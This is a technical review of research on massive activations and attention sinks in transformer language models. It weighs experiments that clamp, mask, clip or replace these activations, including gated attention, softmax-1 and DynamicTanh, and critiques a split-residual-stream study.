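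In shorter experiments with softmax-1, kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.2 with plain gradient descent. The model trained with plain gradient descent predicted much worse, even though it trained for eight times as long. Gradient descent with momentum gave a kurtosis of 5.0 and slightly better predictions than Adam. Because all these models used softmax-1, these results do not show whether gradient descent would prevent massive activations in a model with ordinary attention sinks.

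### Removed or only spread out

Low kurtosis does not show whether a large vector is still needed, because rotating an outlier across many dimensions lowers kurtosis without changing the vector's length. But the published numbers are enough to estimate the length roughly. If each vector has 768 dimensions, the usual width for a GPT-2 model of this size, and consists of one outlier and normally distributed entries, then its kurtosis and largest value determine its root-mean-square size.

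For the standard model, this gives a size of about 280 on the start token and 56 on other tokens. With softmax-1, the sizes are about 59 and 53. With OrthoAdam alone they are 177 and 40, and with both changes 36 and 34. The calculation treats averages over layers as a single vector, so only the large differences are meaningful. These suggest that softmax-1 removes the start token's extra size, whereas OrthoAdam alone leaves the start token more than four times as large as the others. Adding OrthoAdam to softmax-1 reduces the largest start-token value 3.6-fold but the vector's overall size only about 1.6-fold, so much of its effect is to spread the size over more dimensions.

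Optimizer-based methods also work at a larger scale. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. They replaced Adam with Muon, which computes each weight matrix's update as a whole, and used an RMSNorm with a single gain. They also added a learned matrix after the embeddings to redistribute large values. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. With 4-bit rounding, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5. The method added only 2 percent training overhead.

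Park and colleagues conclude that outliers result from training strategies and are not inherent to language models. They make a strong case that extreme values in single dimensions are replaceable. But none of their three changes gives attention heads a new way to contribute little, and one is designed to spread activation size across dimensions. The start token could therefore still have an unusually long vector that damps gradients and supplies a constant key, even if no single entry stands out.

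## What removing them costs

Removing massive activations from a trained model can ruin its predictions, yet models trained without them often predict just as well. The damage shows only that the trained model depends on them. Preventing them during training, without a substitute, tests whether they serve a function the model needs, while training with a substitute tests whether something else can serve that function.

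### Clamping whole dimensions

In the LLaMA2 models, setting at most four values to zero destroys the models' ability to predict text, but setting them to their averages does no harm. Li made a broader edit in three other models, overwriting the three massive dimensions of the residual stream at every layer boundary with either zero or that layer's median.

| Model | Average attention to the start token, before and after | Loss, before and after |
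|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

Overwriting three random dimensions instead raised the loss by at most 0.18. Assigning equal probability to each of Llama 3's 128,256 vocabulary items would give a loss of 11.8, so the clamped Llama model did worse than random guessing.

All three models depend on these dimensions, but only Llama-3-8B lost its attention sink, so losing the sink cannot explain the damage in GPT-2 and Pythia. Ordinary tokens may use the same dimensions for something else. When Owen and colleagues zeroed only GPT-2's massive activations at a single layer, perplexity changed by less than 1 percent. Li's edit also changed every other token and stopped later layers from rebuilding the values. Random dimensions are a weak control for this edit because most of them hold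 small values. Clamping the three dimensions on the start token alone would show whether the damage comes from changing the other tokens or from preventing the rebuilding.

In Llama-3-8B, the attention that had gone to the start token spread thinly over other tokens. The share of attention from each token to itself or to the token just before it hardly changed, but the entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, which is like going from an even spread over 4 tokens to an even spread over 47, in texts of only 128 tokens.

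Li also measured what happens when the same attention pattern acts many times in a row. Let $A$ be a head's matrix of attention weights and $P$ the matrix that sends all attention to the start token. The Kreiss constant of $A - P$ is a lower bound on the largest size of $(A-P)^k$ over all numbers of repetitions $k$. When the constant is high, differences between tokens can persist or even grow for a while before they die out. Clamping raised the constant from 1.4 to 7.4, about the level Li found for randomly shuffled attention weights. So in this model, three dimensions sustain the sink, and the sink damps the exchange between the other tokens, much as the over-mixing theory predicts. Li tested only eight sequences.

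### Hiding them from attention

Shi and colleagues made a gentler edit, changing only what attention reads from the start token and leaving the residual stream intact. In each layer, starting where massive activations emerge, they zeroed the dimensions with the largest RMSNorm gains, varying how many. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, which they had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

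| Share of dimensions zeroed | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask present during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

Partial masking weakened the attention sink and raised the average score by at most half a point. Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks are useful but too rigid. But in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the mask after fine-tuning slightly lowered the score on all five benchmarks they tried.

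The partial mask also probably doesn't remove much of the massive activations. When Shi and colleagues zeroed the start token's largest entries instead of those with the largest gains, accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test, fell from 80.3 to 49.2 percent. Masking up to 70 percent of dimensions by gain did no such damage, so masking by gain must leave most of the entries that matter intact. This fits the finding that outlier dimensions tend to have unusually small gains. A random mask lowered PIQA accuracy to 56.0 percent, as expected if it sometimes included a massive dimension.

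The last row of the table, where every dimension is zeroed, is the most informative. The start token's key and value are then both zero, so each head in effect applies softmax-1 to the remaining tokens. A head can still reduce its output, but in a way the model never learned. The trained model lost 26.5 points when this change was made without fine-tuning, and 2.2 points when it could adjust during fine-tuning.

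The damage also depends on how many layers the mask covers. For the mathematics benchmarks, Shi and colleagues masked only the first layer that has massive activations. Even with a full mask, accuracy stayed at about 21 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and fell from 43.0 to 38.3 percent on the harder Math500.

### Stability under small disturbances

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* proposes a further function for large activations, which is to keep predictions stable when the input changes slightly. The argument starts from a neuron that outputs $\max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$. The neuron switches on or off at the boundary where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, and the distance from $x$ to that boundary is

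$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

For a neuron with weights (3, 4) and no bias, the input (1, −0.5) is 0.2 away from the boundary where the neuron switches off, so a small change can switch it off. The input (1, 100) is 80.6 away. One large entry can therefore move a vector far from the boundaries of many neurons at once, if each neuron gives that entry enough weight. Around such a point the network computes a simpler function, and a small disturbance is less likely to change the answer.

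To test this, the study zeroed the largest activations in three small trained models and attacked each model with tiny changes chosen to alter its predictions. For language models, the attack changes the token embeddings. "Consistency" is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were right.

| Model | Values zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Boundaries near the input |
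|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | 4 | 63.5% → 26.0% | 59.4% → 2.0% | 11.7 → 43.1 |
| Pythia-160m | 6 | 41.2% → 21.1% | 6.6% → 1.0% | 2,483 → 3,256 |
| Image classifier (ViT Tiny) | 4 | 71.9% → 59.4% | 39.8% → 21.9% | 47.6 → 62.0 |

Zeroing as many random activations changed accuracy by less than one point and consistency by about two at most.

The theory predicts the rise in nearby boundaries. The fall in consistency is harder to interpret, because a model that has lost more than half its accuracy is probably fragile for other reasons too. The proof covers fully connected networks with residual connections but leaves out attention and normalization. In the small GPT, the large activations appear on every token, so they are closer to residual sinks than to massive activations on a start token. This is consistent with the study's explanation that a language model predicts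 from every token and each prediction would need its own protection. By the same logic, a huge value on the start token alone would do little to stabilize later predictions, so the theory explains less about LLaMA2-7B.

### Dependence without irreplaceability

These edits show that many trained models depend on their massive activations, or on the dimensions that carry them, but not that a model has to have them. All the weights adjust to one another during training, so removing an arbitrary feature can do as much damage as removing an essential one. The later layers of LLaMA2-7B, for example, have only received start-token vectors dominated by two huge entries, and removing those entries gives them inputs unlike any they trained on.

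The beginning-of-text marker in Barbero and colleagues' small models was such a convention. Shi and colleagues' result with a full mask suggests something similar, since fine-tuning recovered more than nine tenths of the loss. But their result covers only what attention reads, because the massive activations could remain in the residual stream, where the feed-forward blocks still received them.

To learn whether a model can do without massive activations altogether, one has to train it without them.

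### Clipping the stream during training

The bluntest way to remove massive activations is to cap every value in the residual stream. Qiu, Huang and colleagues did this in their 2-billion-parameter models, whose largest activation normally reached 6,000. With a cap of 10 or 100, training diverged early and the loss never recovered. With a cap of 1,000, the loss spiked frequently and ended at 1.970 instead of 1.964, a perplexity about 0.6 percent higher.

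In a second set of runs, which used gated attention, the model trained successfully even with a cap of 10 and lost only 0.003. With a cap of 1,000 it lost 0.001. Ordinary values can evidently fit within a narrow range, so a cap of 100 is unlikely to have been too tight for them. The standard model needed the effect of the large values on attention.

The instability of the clipped runs is some of the better evidence that massive activations serve a needed function, at least under this training recipe. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report those runs only at a learning rate of 0.0043, more than 14 times the rate that Sun, Canziani and colleagues use for their 7-billion-parameter models. A lower rate might have kept the runs stable.

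Clipping is also an unusually harsh way to limit activations. Once an entry is capped, small changes to the weights that produce it no longer change its value, so no gradient flows back through it. Normalizing the output of each block avoids this problem and did not hurt prediction.

### The conflict over DynamicTanh

Two of the research groups also removed the normalization that makes large values useful, and got opposite results. Both replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which computes

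$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It treats each entry separately, so no entry can shrink the others. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.1 whether its neighbour is 1 or 2,622. Large entries also gain nothing from growing further, because 10 and 2,622 both come out as almost exactly 1. Under DynamicTanh, a massive activation can neither rescale a vector nor reduce it to a constant.

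| | 7-billion-parameter models | 2-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 10 billion by the listed steps, 100 billion as stated | 120 billion |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Learning rate with DynamicTanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Result with RMSNorm | perplexity 10.1 | loss 1.964 |
| Result with DynamicTanh | perplexity 10.0 | loss 2.216 |
| Largest activation, RMSNorm → DynamicTanh | 3,818 → 153 | 6,000 → 73 |

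The change did not hurt performance in the larger models, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained. It raised the share of heads with attention sinks from 46 to 61 percent, so the start token still became recognizable in some other way. In the smaller models of Qiu, Huang and colleagues, the change raised the loss substantially. They report an increase of 0.259, although the two losses they list differ by 0.252. Either increase makes perplexity nearly 30 percent higher.

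The learning rate is the most likely explanation. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tried four rates for DynamicTanh, from 0.0005 to 0.004, and plain DynamicTanh converged only at the lowest, so an even lower rate might have worked better. They also give no result for RMSNorm at 0.0005, so their comparison mixes the effect of the normalization with the effect of a learning rate almost nine times lower. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut their standard model's learning rate to a quarter, its loss rose by about 0.16. Their runs were short, which probably made the increase larger, but the result shows that a gap of 0.25 need not come from the normalization alone.

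The other set-up may hide a real weakness in DynamicTanh. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained every design at a default learning rate of 0.0003, at which DynamicTanh is stable. Higher rates would have done little for their standard model (perplexity was 10.0 at twice the rate and 10.2 at four times), so the low rate did not put DynamicTanh at a disadvantage. If DynamicTanh can't tolerate high learning rates, these runs would not show it. The runs were also too short to show a deficit that builds up late in training. By the listed steps, a 7-billion-parameter model saw fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, compared with 60 in the smaller models.

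Tuning may also have contributed. Neither paper reports a search over the starting value of $\alpha$, which determines how soon tanh flattens out. LeCun and Zhu, who co-wrote the 7-billion-parameter study, had helped introduce DynamicTanh in 2025 and may have known how to set it up.

But two further variants suggest that the learning rate probably doesn't explain everything. With gated attention, DynamicTanh trained stably even at a learning rate of 0.0043 and did best at 0.002, well inside the range that Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested. Its loss was still 0.084 higher than that of RMSNorm with the same gates. Adding a second gate after each DynamicTanh layer reduced the gap to 0.018, measured against a model with equivalent gates after RMSNorm. So at least in this set-up, RMSNorm's shared denominator is useful, and explicit gates can provide most of the same benefit.

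That supports the claim that some function is needed, but it does not single out massive activations, because DynamicTanh removes rescaling for every token at once, including whatever residual sinks do. The 7-billion-parameter result is evidence against irreplaceability, but only for short training at a modest learning rate. The missing experiment is to train the same model on the same data with each normalization at each learning rate, for more than 100 billion tokens.

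### Giving each head a gate

Suppression becomes much cheaper when the model gets another way to do the same job. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention. The best one multiplies the output $Y$ of each head by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta).$$

Here $X$ is the normalized vector of the attending token, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If the gate is 0.02, the head contributes 2 percent of what it retrieved. To get the same effect without a gate, the head would have to put about 98 percent of its attention on a start token whose value vector is near zero.

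In models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens, this gate lowered average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Extra attention heads or experts (alternative feed-forward blocks) that added at least as many parameters as the gate lowered it only to about 5.95. A version with a single gate value per head reached 5.792 with only 1.6 million added parameters. The average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent.

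Many of the learned gate values are close to zero, so the models do use the gates to reduce heads' outputs. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to this sparsity and the rest to the extra nonlinearity that a gate adds between two linear maps, the one that produces the value vectors and the one that writes a head's output to the residual stream. The better perplexity therefore isn't evidence that sinks or massive activations were hurting the standard model.

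Gates also made training more stable. Doubling the learning rate to 0.008 raised the perplexity of a standard 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters from 7.42 to 9.20, while the gated version stayed near 7.3. Normalizing the standard model's block outputs also prevented the rise, with perplexity at 7.41. Clipping and DynamicTanh, by contrast, had made training less stable at high learning rates.

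Sun, Canziani and colleagues then tested what a gate has to depend on by training 7-billion-parameter models with three kinds of gate. Some gates were computed from the current residual vector, some were computed only from a fixed signal, and some were learned constants.

| What the gate depends on | Gate values | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | none | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
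| Current residual vector | one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current residual vector | one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current residual vector | one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Position in the text | not specified | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
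| The token's embedding | not specified | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Only gates that read the current vector brought the largest activation down to a few hundred. A constant gate can only weaken a head for every token at once, which doesn't help a head that is useful only occasionally. A gate that reads only the token's embedding has no information about the preceding words, which may be why it removed some of the sinks but left most. A single gate for all heads can't turn off one head while leaving another on, and many sinks remained with that gate too.

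This pattern identifies the function more closely than the equal perplexities do. The peak fell most when the gate could do what a sink does, which is to reduce a head's contribution depending on the context. Static gates also halved the peak, perhaps because any extra parameter can disturb the formation of massive activations. Like An and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the pattern suggests that the function is necessary but that other mechanisms can perform it in place of massive activations.

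A replacement for massive activations works best when the model is trained with it from the start. Shi and colleagues added gated attention to Qwen3-4B during fine-tuning, long after its massive activations had formed. PIQA accuracy was 74.3 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, and scores on the four other benchmarks were also lower. The finished model still depended on its old mechanism, even though the same kind of gate improves models that have it from the first training step.

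### Production models

Developers have released large models with each kind of substitute. Qwen3-Next has gated attention, and its residual stream peaks at only 38.5. GPT-OSS gives each head a learned sink, which is softmax-1 with the 1 in the denominator replaced by $\exp(s)$, where $s$ is a learned score. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found no prominent massive activations in either model. Attention sinks were weak in Qwen3-Next and absent from the real tokens in GPT-OSS. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, the two models in the comparison with neither kind of substitute, have both massive activations and attention sinks.

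GPT-OSS is consistent with the failure of static gates because its gating depends on the text, even though $s$ is a fixed number. The share of attention that the learned sink absorbs varies with the scores of the other tokens. Suppose $s$ is 8. If 1,000 tokens all have a score of 0, the learned sink takes 75 percent of the attention and the head outputs little. If one of those tokens scores 12 instead, the learned sink takes less than 2 percent and almost all the rest goes to that token.

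These models are the strongest evidence that massive activations can be replaced at scale, because they are large, widely used systems rather than short experimental runs. They are weaker evidence about what keeps the activations small, because nobody has published a matched Qwen3-Next without gates. The gates are unlikely to be the whole reason its largest activation is only 38.5. Qwen3-Next also uses linear attention in most of its layers, but when Qiu, Huang and colleagues combined linear and gated attention in their own 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation was still 1,100. Linear attention alone doesn't explain the low peak either, since massive activations also appear in other models that mix linear and full attention layers.

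The residual sinks that remain in both models are consistent with the rescaling view, because neither a gate on the attention heads nor a learned sink can rescale the input to every block.

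## What persistence in the readout channel shows

Vemula infers from the split-stream experiment that massive activations are probably functional. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. If massive activations exist only because one stream serves as both scratchpad and readout, a model with a separate readout channel should have none in that channel.
2. Ledger Residuals give the model a separate readout channel.
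3. A fixed dimension of that channel still stands out on the start token.
4. Massive activations therefore do not exist only because of the double role.
5. They therefore probably serve a function.

Step 4 holds if the outlier in the readout channel is a massive activation and did not leak in from the scratch stream, but both conditions are doubtful. Step 5 also assumes that if the double role does not explain massive activations, they must serve a function. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace massive activations to pre-norm, which Vemula left in place, so an outlier that survives the split could still be a by-product of the architecture.

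### What each view predicts

The split model keeps softmax attention and RMSNorm. The input to each layer is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(D_l + \mu_l \odot C_l),$$

where $\mu_l$ is a small learned coefficient. The layers therefore work on the scratch stream $D$ much as they would on an ordinary residual stream. Heads with nothing to fetch still have to put their attention somewhere, and the gradients of later tokens still collect on the token that receives it.

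The readout channel $C$ has much less influence on the layers, which read it only through $\mu_l$. It mainly feeds the final matrix, which predicts each next token from the current token's own vector. The start token's vector in $C$ therefore directly affects only the prediction of the second token.

Vemula does not derive predictions from the competing views, but these follow from the equations:

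| View | Scratch stream $D$ | Readout channel $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| One stream is doing two jobs | No outlier | No outlier |
| By-product of normalization | Outlier on the start token | Possible, but no particular reason for one |
| Attention bias | Outlier on the start token | Little use for one, because attention barely reads $C$ |
| Rescaling | Residual sink, and an outlier on the start token that supports the attention sink | Perhaps a residual sink, because the final RMSNorm also has a shared denominator |
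| Gradient regulation | Outlier on the start token | Little use for one, because $\mu_l$ shrinks the gradients that later tokens send to $C$ |
| Observed | Outlier, 2.63 times as large on the start token as on average | Outlier, 3.36 times as large on the start token as on average |

Four of the five views predict the outlier in $D$, so the experiment cannot distinguish among them. It does count against the view that outliers arise because one stream holds both the scratch work and the answer. Vemula emphasizes the outlier in $C$, but the one in $D$ is better evidence against this view. By the end of training the model decodes nothing from $D$, so an outlier there cannot be protecting the answer from the scratch work.

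One loophole remains because the share of $D$ in the readout falls to zero only gradually, so $D$ still serves both roles early in training. McClendon and colleagues found that the three dimensions that end up largest in Pythia-410m are already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. An outlier could therefore form in $D$ before that share reaches zero, then persist because later layers have learned to rely on it.

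### Copied or rebuilt

According to Vemula, the model rebuilds the outlier in the readout channel. The update rule for that channel allows a simpler explanation. What each layer offers to $C$ is the scratch stream itself, after the layer has updated it:

$$C_{l+1} = C_l + g_l\,P(D_{l+1}).$$

Here $g_l$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map that starts as the identity, which means that it initially passes its input through unchanged. Since $C$ starts at zero, its final value is

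$$C_L = \sum_{l=1}^{L} g_{l-1}\,P(D_l).$$

As long as $P$ is close to the identity, every dimension of $C$ is a weighted sum of the same dimension of $D$ at different depths. If the start token has a value of 40 in some dimension of $D$ throughout the network and the gates add up to 2, the same dimension of $C$ ends up at 80, even if no part of the model depends on that value being in $C$.

The location of the outlier suggests that it was copied from $D$ to $C$. In the 290-million-parameter split model, the leading dimension is 22 in both streams, and the two streams of the smaller model also share a leading dimension. The standard transformer of the larger size has its outlier in dimension 828, so the stream has more than 800 dimensions. If $C$ had developed an outlier independently, the chance of it landing in the same dimension as the one in $D$ would be less than 1 in 800. McClendon and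 colleagues found that the leading dimensions change with the random seed, so the architecture gives no reason to favour dimension 22.

However, the shared dimension does not prove that the copy is useless. The layers read the sum of $D$ and a little of $C$, so an outlier in $C$ reinforces the one in $D$ only if both are in the same dimension. Training could also easily have kept the outlier out. Vemula describes $P$ as low-rank, but a low-rank matrix cannot equal the identity, so $P$ is presumably the identity plus a low-rank correction. A rank-one correction is enough to delete one dimension.

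The outlier weakens between $D$ and $C$, where its ratio to a typical dimension falls from 17.8 to 7.0. Perhaps $P$ learned to suppress part of it. Or the gates may be responsible, because they start out biased to stay closed in early layers and open in late ones, and the large values fade towards the end of the network.

There may have been little training pressure to remove the rest. On the start token, an outlier in $C$ directly harms only one prediction in each text, and that prediction is poor anyway because the model has seen only a single token. The outlier might even help by raising the denominator of the final RMSNorm, which shrinks the other entries and makes the prediction less confident. Low confidence is appropriate when almost any word could come next. This would be a real function, but it would serve the readout and be unrelated to attention sinks.

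The protection of $C$ also makes a copied outlier hard to remove before the readout. In LLaMA2-7B, a late block cancels the massive activations just before the readout, so a standard transformer can keep a large constant through its middle layers and still end with a clean vector. In the split model, a layer can subtract a value from $C$ only if $D$ has the opposite sign in that dimension or $P$ reverses the sign, and flipping the sign in $D$ would disturb the constant that attention uses.

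Copying can also explain part of the sparsity result. Under the stronger penalty, the same dimension led in 96 percent of layers instead of 58 percent. A channel that layers rarely write to rarely changes. Suppose a model has 24 layers and only layers 5 and 20 write to $C$. The contents of $C$ stay the same from layer 5 to layer 19, so the same dimension leads in all 15 layers. A sparsity penalty should therefore produce high persistence even for a useless outlier. It explains the stronger concentration on the start token less directly. That could arise if the few remaining writes happened at depths where the outlier in $D$ was most concentrated.

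### What the measures pick up

The fixed-dimension ratio averages each dimension's absolute value over all tokens, then divides the largest average by the median. Start-token concentration divides the leading dimension's size on the start token by its average size over all tokens. Averaging over tokens works well for residual sinks, which are large on most tokens, but dilutes massive activations, which are large on only one or two.

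An invented example shows how much. Take a text of 1,024 tokens in which one dimension has a value of 2,000 on the start token and 0.2 on every other token, while a typical dimension averages 0.2. The average for the first dimension is

$$\frac{2{,}000 + 1{,}023 \times 0.2}{1{,}024} \approx 2.15,$$

which gives a ratio of about 11 and a concentration of about 930. The table compares this with an invented residual sink, which has a value of 5.66 on every token, and with the published results.

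| Pattern | Fixed-dimension ratio | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Invented massive activation: 2,000 on the start token, 0.2 elsewhere | 11 | 930 |
| Invented residual sink: 5.66 on every token | 28.3 | 1 |
| Vemula's standard transformer, 290 million parameters | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Vemula's readout channel $C$, 290 million parameters | 7.0 | 3.36 |

The ratio is higher for a modest residual sink than for a massive activation of 2,000. It also depends on text length, so the same massive activation would have a ratio of 79 in a text of 128 tokens and 3.4 in one of 4,096. Concentration distinguishes the two patterns much better, and by that measure the standard transformer has a residual sink. The outlier in the readout channel is also far closer to a residual sink than to the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B.

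Multiplying the two published measures roughly estimates the outlier's size on the start token, as a multiple of a typical dimension's average. Vemula does not report this product, and it is approximate because the published figures presumably average over layers. It is about 29 in the standard transformer, 24 in $C$, 30 in $C$ with the stronger penalty and 47 in $D$. On the other tokens, the leading dimension is about 28 times the typical size in the standard transformer but only 7 times in $C$.

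So the outlier in $C$ seems about as large on the start token as the standard transformer's. Its concentration is three times as high mainly because it shrank on all the other tokens. The split apparently removed most of a residual sink and left the start token about as it was, which is different from a massive activation returning. Saying that the model "rebuilt" a start-token feature also assumes that the standard model had one.

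Qiu and colleagues rank dimensions by nearly the same average to find residual sinks. They find that GPT-OSS has residual sinks but no prominent massive activations, so a ratio based on averages over tokens would show an outlier in GPT-OSS even without prominent massive activations.

A better measure would compare the largest value on the start token with the median on that same token, as McClendon and colleagues do for whichever token carries the attention sink. They found that this ratio can keep rising during training while the massive activation shrinks, because the median falls faster. The underlying values should therefore appear alongside the ratios.

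The models' small size probably does not explain the weak concentration. *From Attention to Activation* reports a value of 7,018 on the start token of a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. A baseline with such an unmistakable massive activation would have made the split a much sharper test.

### How far the training runs support the result

Vemula trained each configuration once, so it is unclear how much of any difference between them comes from the design rather than from random variation between runs. That variation can be large. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained the same small transformer with three random seeds, and the first token received on average 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 percent of the attention. These models had only about a million parameters and trained for 1,500 steps, so larger models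 may vary less.

Vemula anticipates this objection, noting that the result held at two scales and under two sparsity penalties, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The concentration in the readout channel was 3.04 in the smaller split model, 3.36 and 4.69 in the two larger ones, and close to 1 in both standard transformers. The split very probably changes how the outlier is distributed over tokens.

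Two runs with different penalties provide less independent evidence than two runs with different seeds would. Leading dimensions normally differ between seeds, but dimension 22 leads in both of the larger split models, so the two runs presumably began from the same random weights and saw the same data. More runs also cannot resolve the concerns about copying or the measures, because each run has the same path from $D$ to $C$ and uses the same averages over tokens.

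The comparison between scales is also unreliable because the larger models probably trained on too little text or with poorly chosen settings. Perplexity was about 41 at 160 million parameters and about 56 at 290 million, although both sizes used the same text collection and vocabulary. A larger model should have lower perplexity when both train to convergence, as Vemula says they did. The same dimension led in 54 percent of layers in the smaller standard transformer and 92 percent in the larger one, which Vemula takes as evidence that the outlier gets stronger with scale, but the ratio fell from 34 to 28.3. Any difference between the two sizes could also come from the difference in training.

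Within each size, the configurations reach about the same loss, so better or worse training can't explain the outlier in the split model. But a comparison among poorly trained models may miss what happens in well-trained ones. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that early in training no value on the sink token was much larger than the next largest, and that the gap between the leading group of values and the rest kept growing until training ended. Models that stop training early may never reach the stage at which massive activations are clearly separate from other values.

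The sparsity result is also mixed. Vemula concludes that the stronger penalty intensified the outlier, but the outlier's ratio to a typical dimension fell slightly.

Finally, the quantization test rounded only the weights, so it was too mild to show whether moving the outlier has practical consequences. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different residual design, compared two versions of LLaMA-3.2-1B that had almost equal perplexities at 16 bits. When both weights and activations were rounded to 8 bits, perplexity rose from 9.05 to 9.85 in one version and from 8.98 to 30.19 in the other.

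### Other designs that add a place or a path

The register tokens that Darcet and colleagues added to vision models are the most encouraging precedent for the two-jobs view, because they cleared the outliers from the image patches. The vision model discards the registers at the end, and nothing copies their contents into the patch vectors. A model with Ledger Residuals also discards its scratch stream, but every entry in the readout channel comes from that stream. A closer analogue of a register would let the outlier stay in $D$ and give $C$ its own source.

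In language models, adding a position to the sequence has not prevented massive activations. They still formed when Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned sink token to GPT-2, which provides another place to store the constant but no new way to produce it.

Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, change the path between layers. Instead of adding all earlier outputs together, each layer takes a weighted average of them:

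$$h_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i \to l}\, s_i, \qquad \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i \to l} = 1,$$

where $s_0$ is the token's embedding and the other $s_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers. A softmax computes the weights. If massive activations came from the unlimited running sum, this design should reduce them.

Two studies reached opposite results. Luo and colleagues converted existing models to Attention Residuals and continued training for 500 steps. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the largest activation was 84.4, compared with 5.2 in a control trained for the same number of steps with ordinary residuals. Average attention to the start token was 56 percent, compared with 11 percent in the original model. They attribute this to the second softmax, which weights the outputs of earlier layers. When a layer needs its input to stay close to a particular state, and only one earlier output is close to it, nearly all the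 weight has to go to that output, which is the same problem that attention heads have with tokens.

Luo and colleagues give a maximum of only 4.7 for the original LLaMA-3.2-1B, which cannot be the largest value in its residual stream. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in that model, and by definition those exceed 100. Mao and colleagues measured 8.8 even after normalization. Luo and colleagues describe their figures as averages over "all output components within the transformer stack", which suggests they measured the outputs of individual blocks. The comparison shows that the conversion made some activations more extreme, but not that it created massive activations in the usual sense. It also used an unofficial implementation, and 500 steps may be too few for a model to adapt to a new path between its layers.

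Rizwan and colleagues trained their small models from scratch and did measure the vectors that enter each layer. Attention Residuals lowered the largest value, averaged over layers, from 97.9 to 38.9. They note that part of this reduction is automatic, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest input. The average share of attention on the first token barely changed, from 18 to 20 percent. Both models also failed to learn the retrieval task, scoring below the 8.3 percent expected from guessing. Neither study reports whether the large values belong to the start token or to a fixed dimension, so together they provide little evidence about whether a new path between layers removes massive activations.

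In the conversion experiment, Luo and colleagues also combined Attention Residuals with changes to token attention alone. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a method based on softmax-1 lowered the largest activation from 84.4 to 13.8, and gated attention lowered it to 14.9. Applying softmax-1 to the weights between layers as well lowered it only slightly further, to 12.5. Most of the large values therefore seem to depend on how heads attend to tokens, even in a model with an unusual residual path, which agrees with the attention-bias view.

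Hyper-Connections give a model several residual streams but do not assign them different roles. In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) copy the initial vector $n$ times and let the model learn how each layer reads from the copies, writes to them and mixes them. In a model with 1 billion parameters, four copies lowered the validation loss from 2.811 to 2.781. The model adds the streams together before the readout, so every stream contributes to the answer, and the design does not test what happens when one is left out.

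A model with several streams can also behave almost as if it had one. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that one stream in their four-stream models supplied most of each layer's input and received most of its output. Streams hardly mixed after the first layers, and switching off most of the mixing slightly improved perplexity in the medium-sized model, from 26.22 to 25.93. Ledger Residuals could likewise behave almost as if they had one stream if $C$ is mostly a delayed copy of $D$.

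Large values do occur in such models at scale. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with 314 billion parameters and four streams in which large outliers built up from layer to layer. The original design could multiply a layer's output by up to 2 when writing it to a stream. Gradually lowering that limit to 1 during training restrained the build-up. The model also had gated attention, so heads already had another way to contribute little. The outliers may therefore be closer to residual sinks than to massive activations on the start token. Their dependence on the write multiplier fits the idea that unlimited accumulation makes large values possible.

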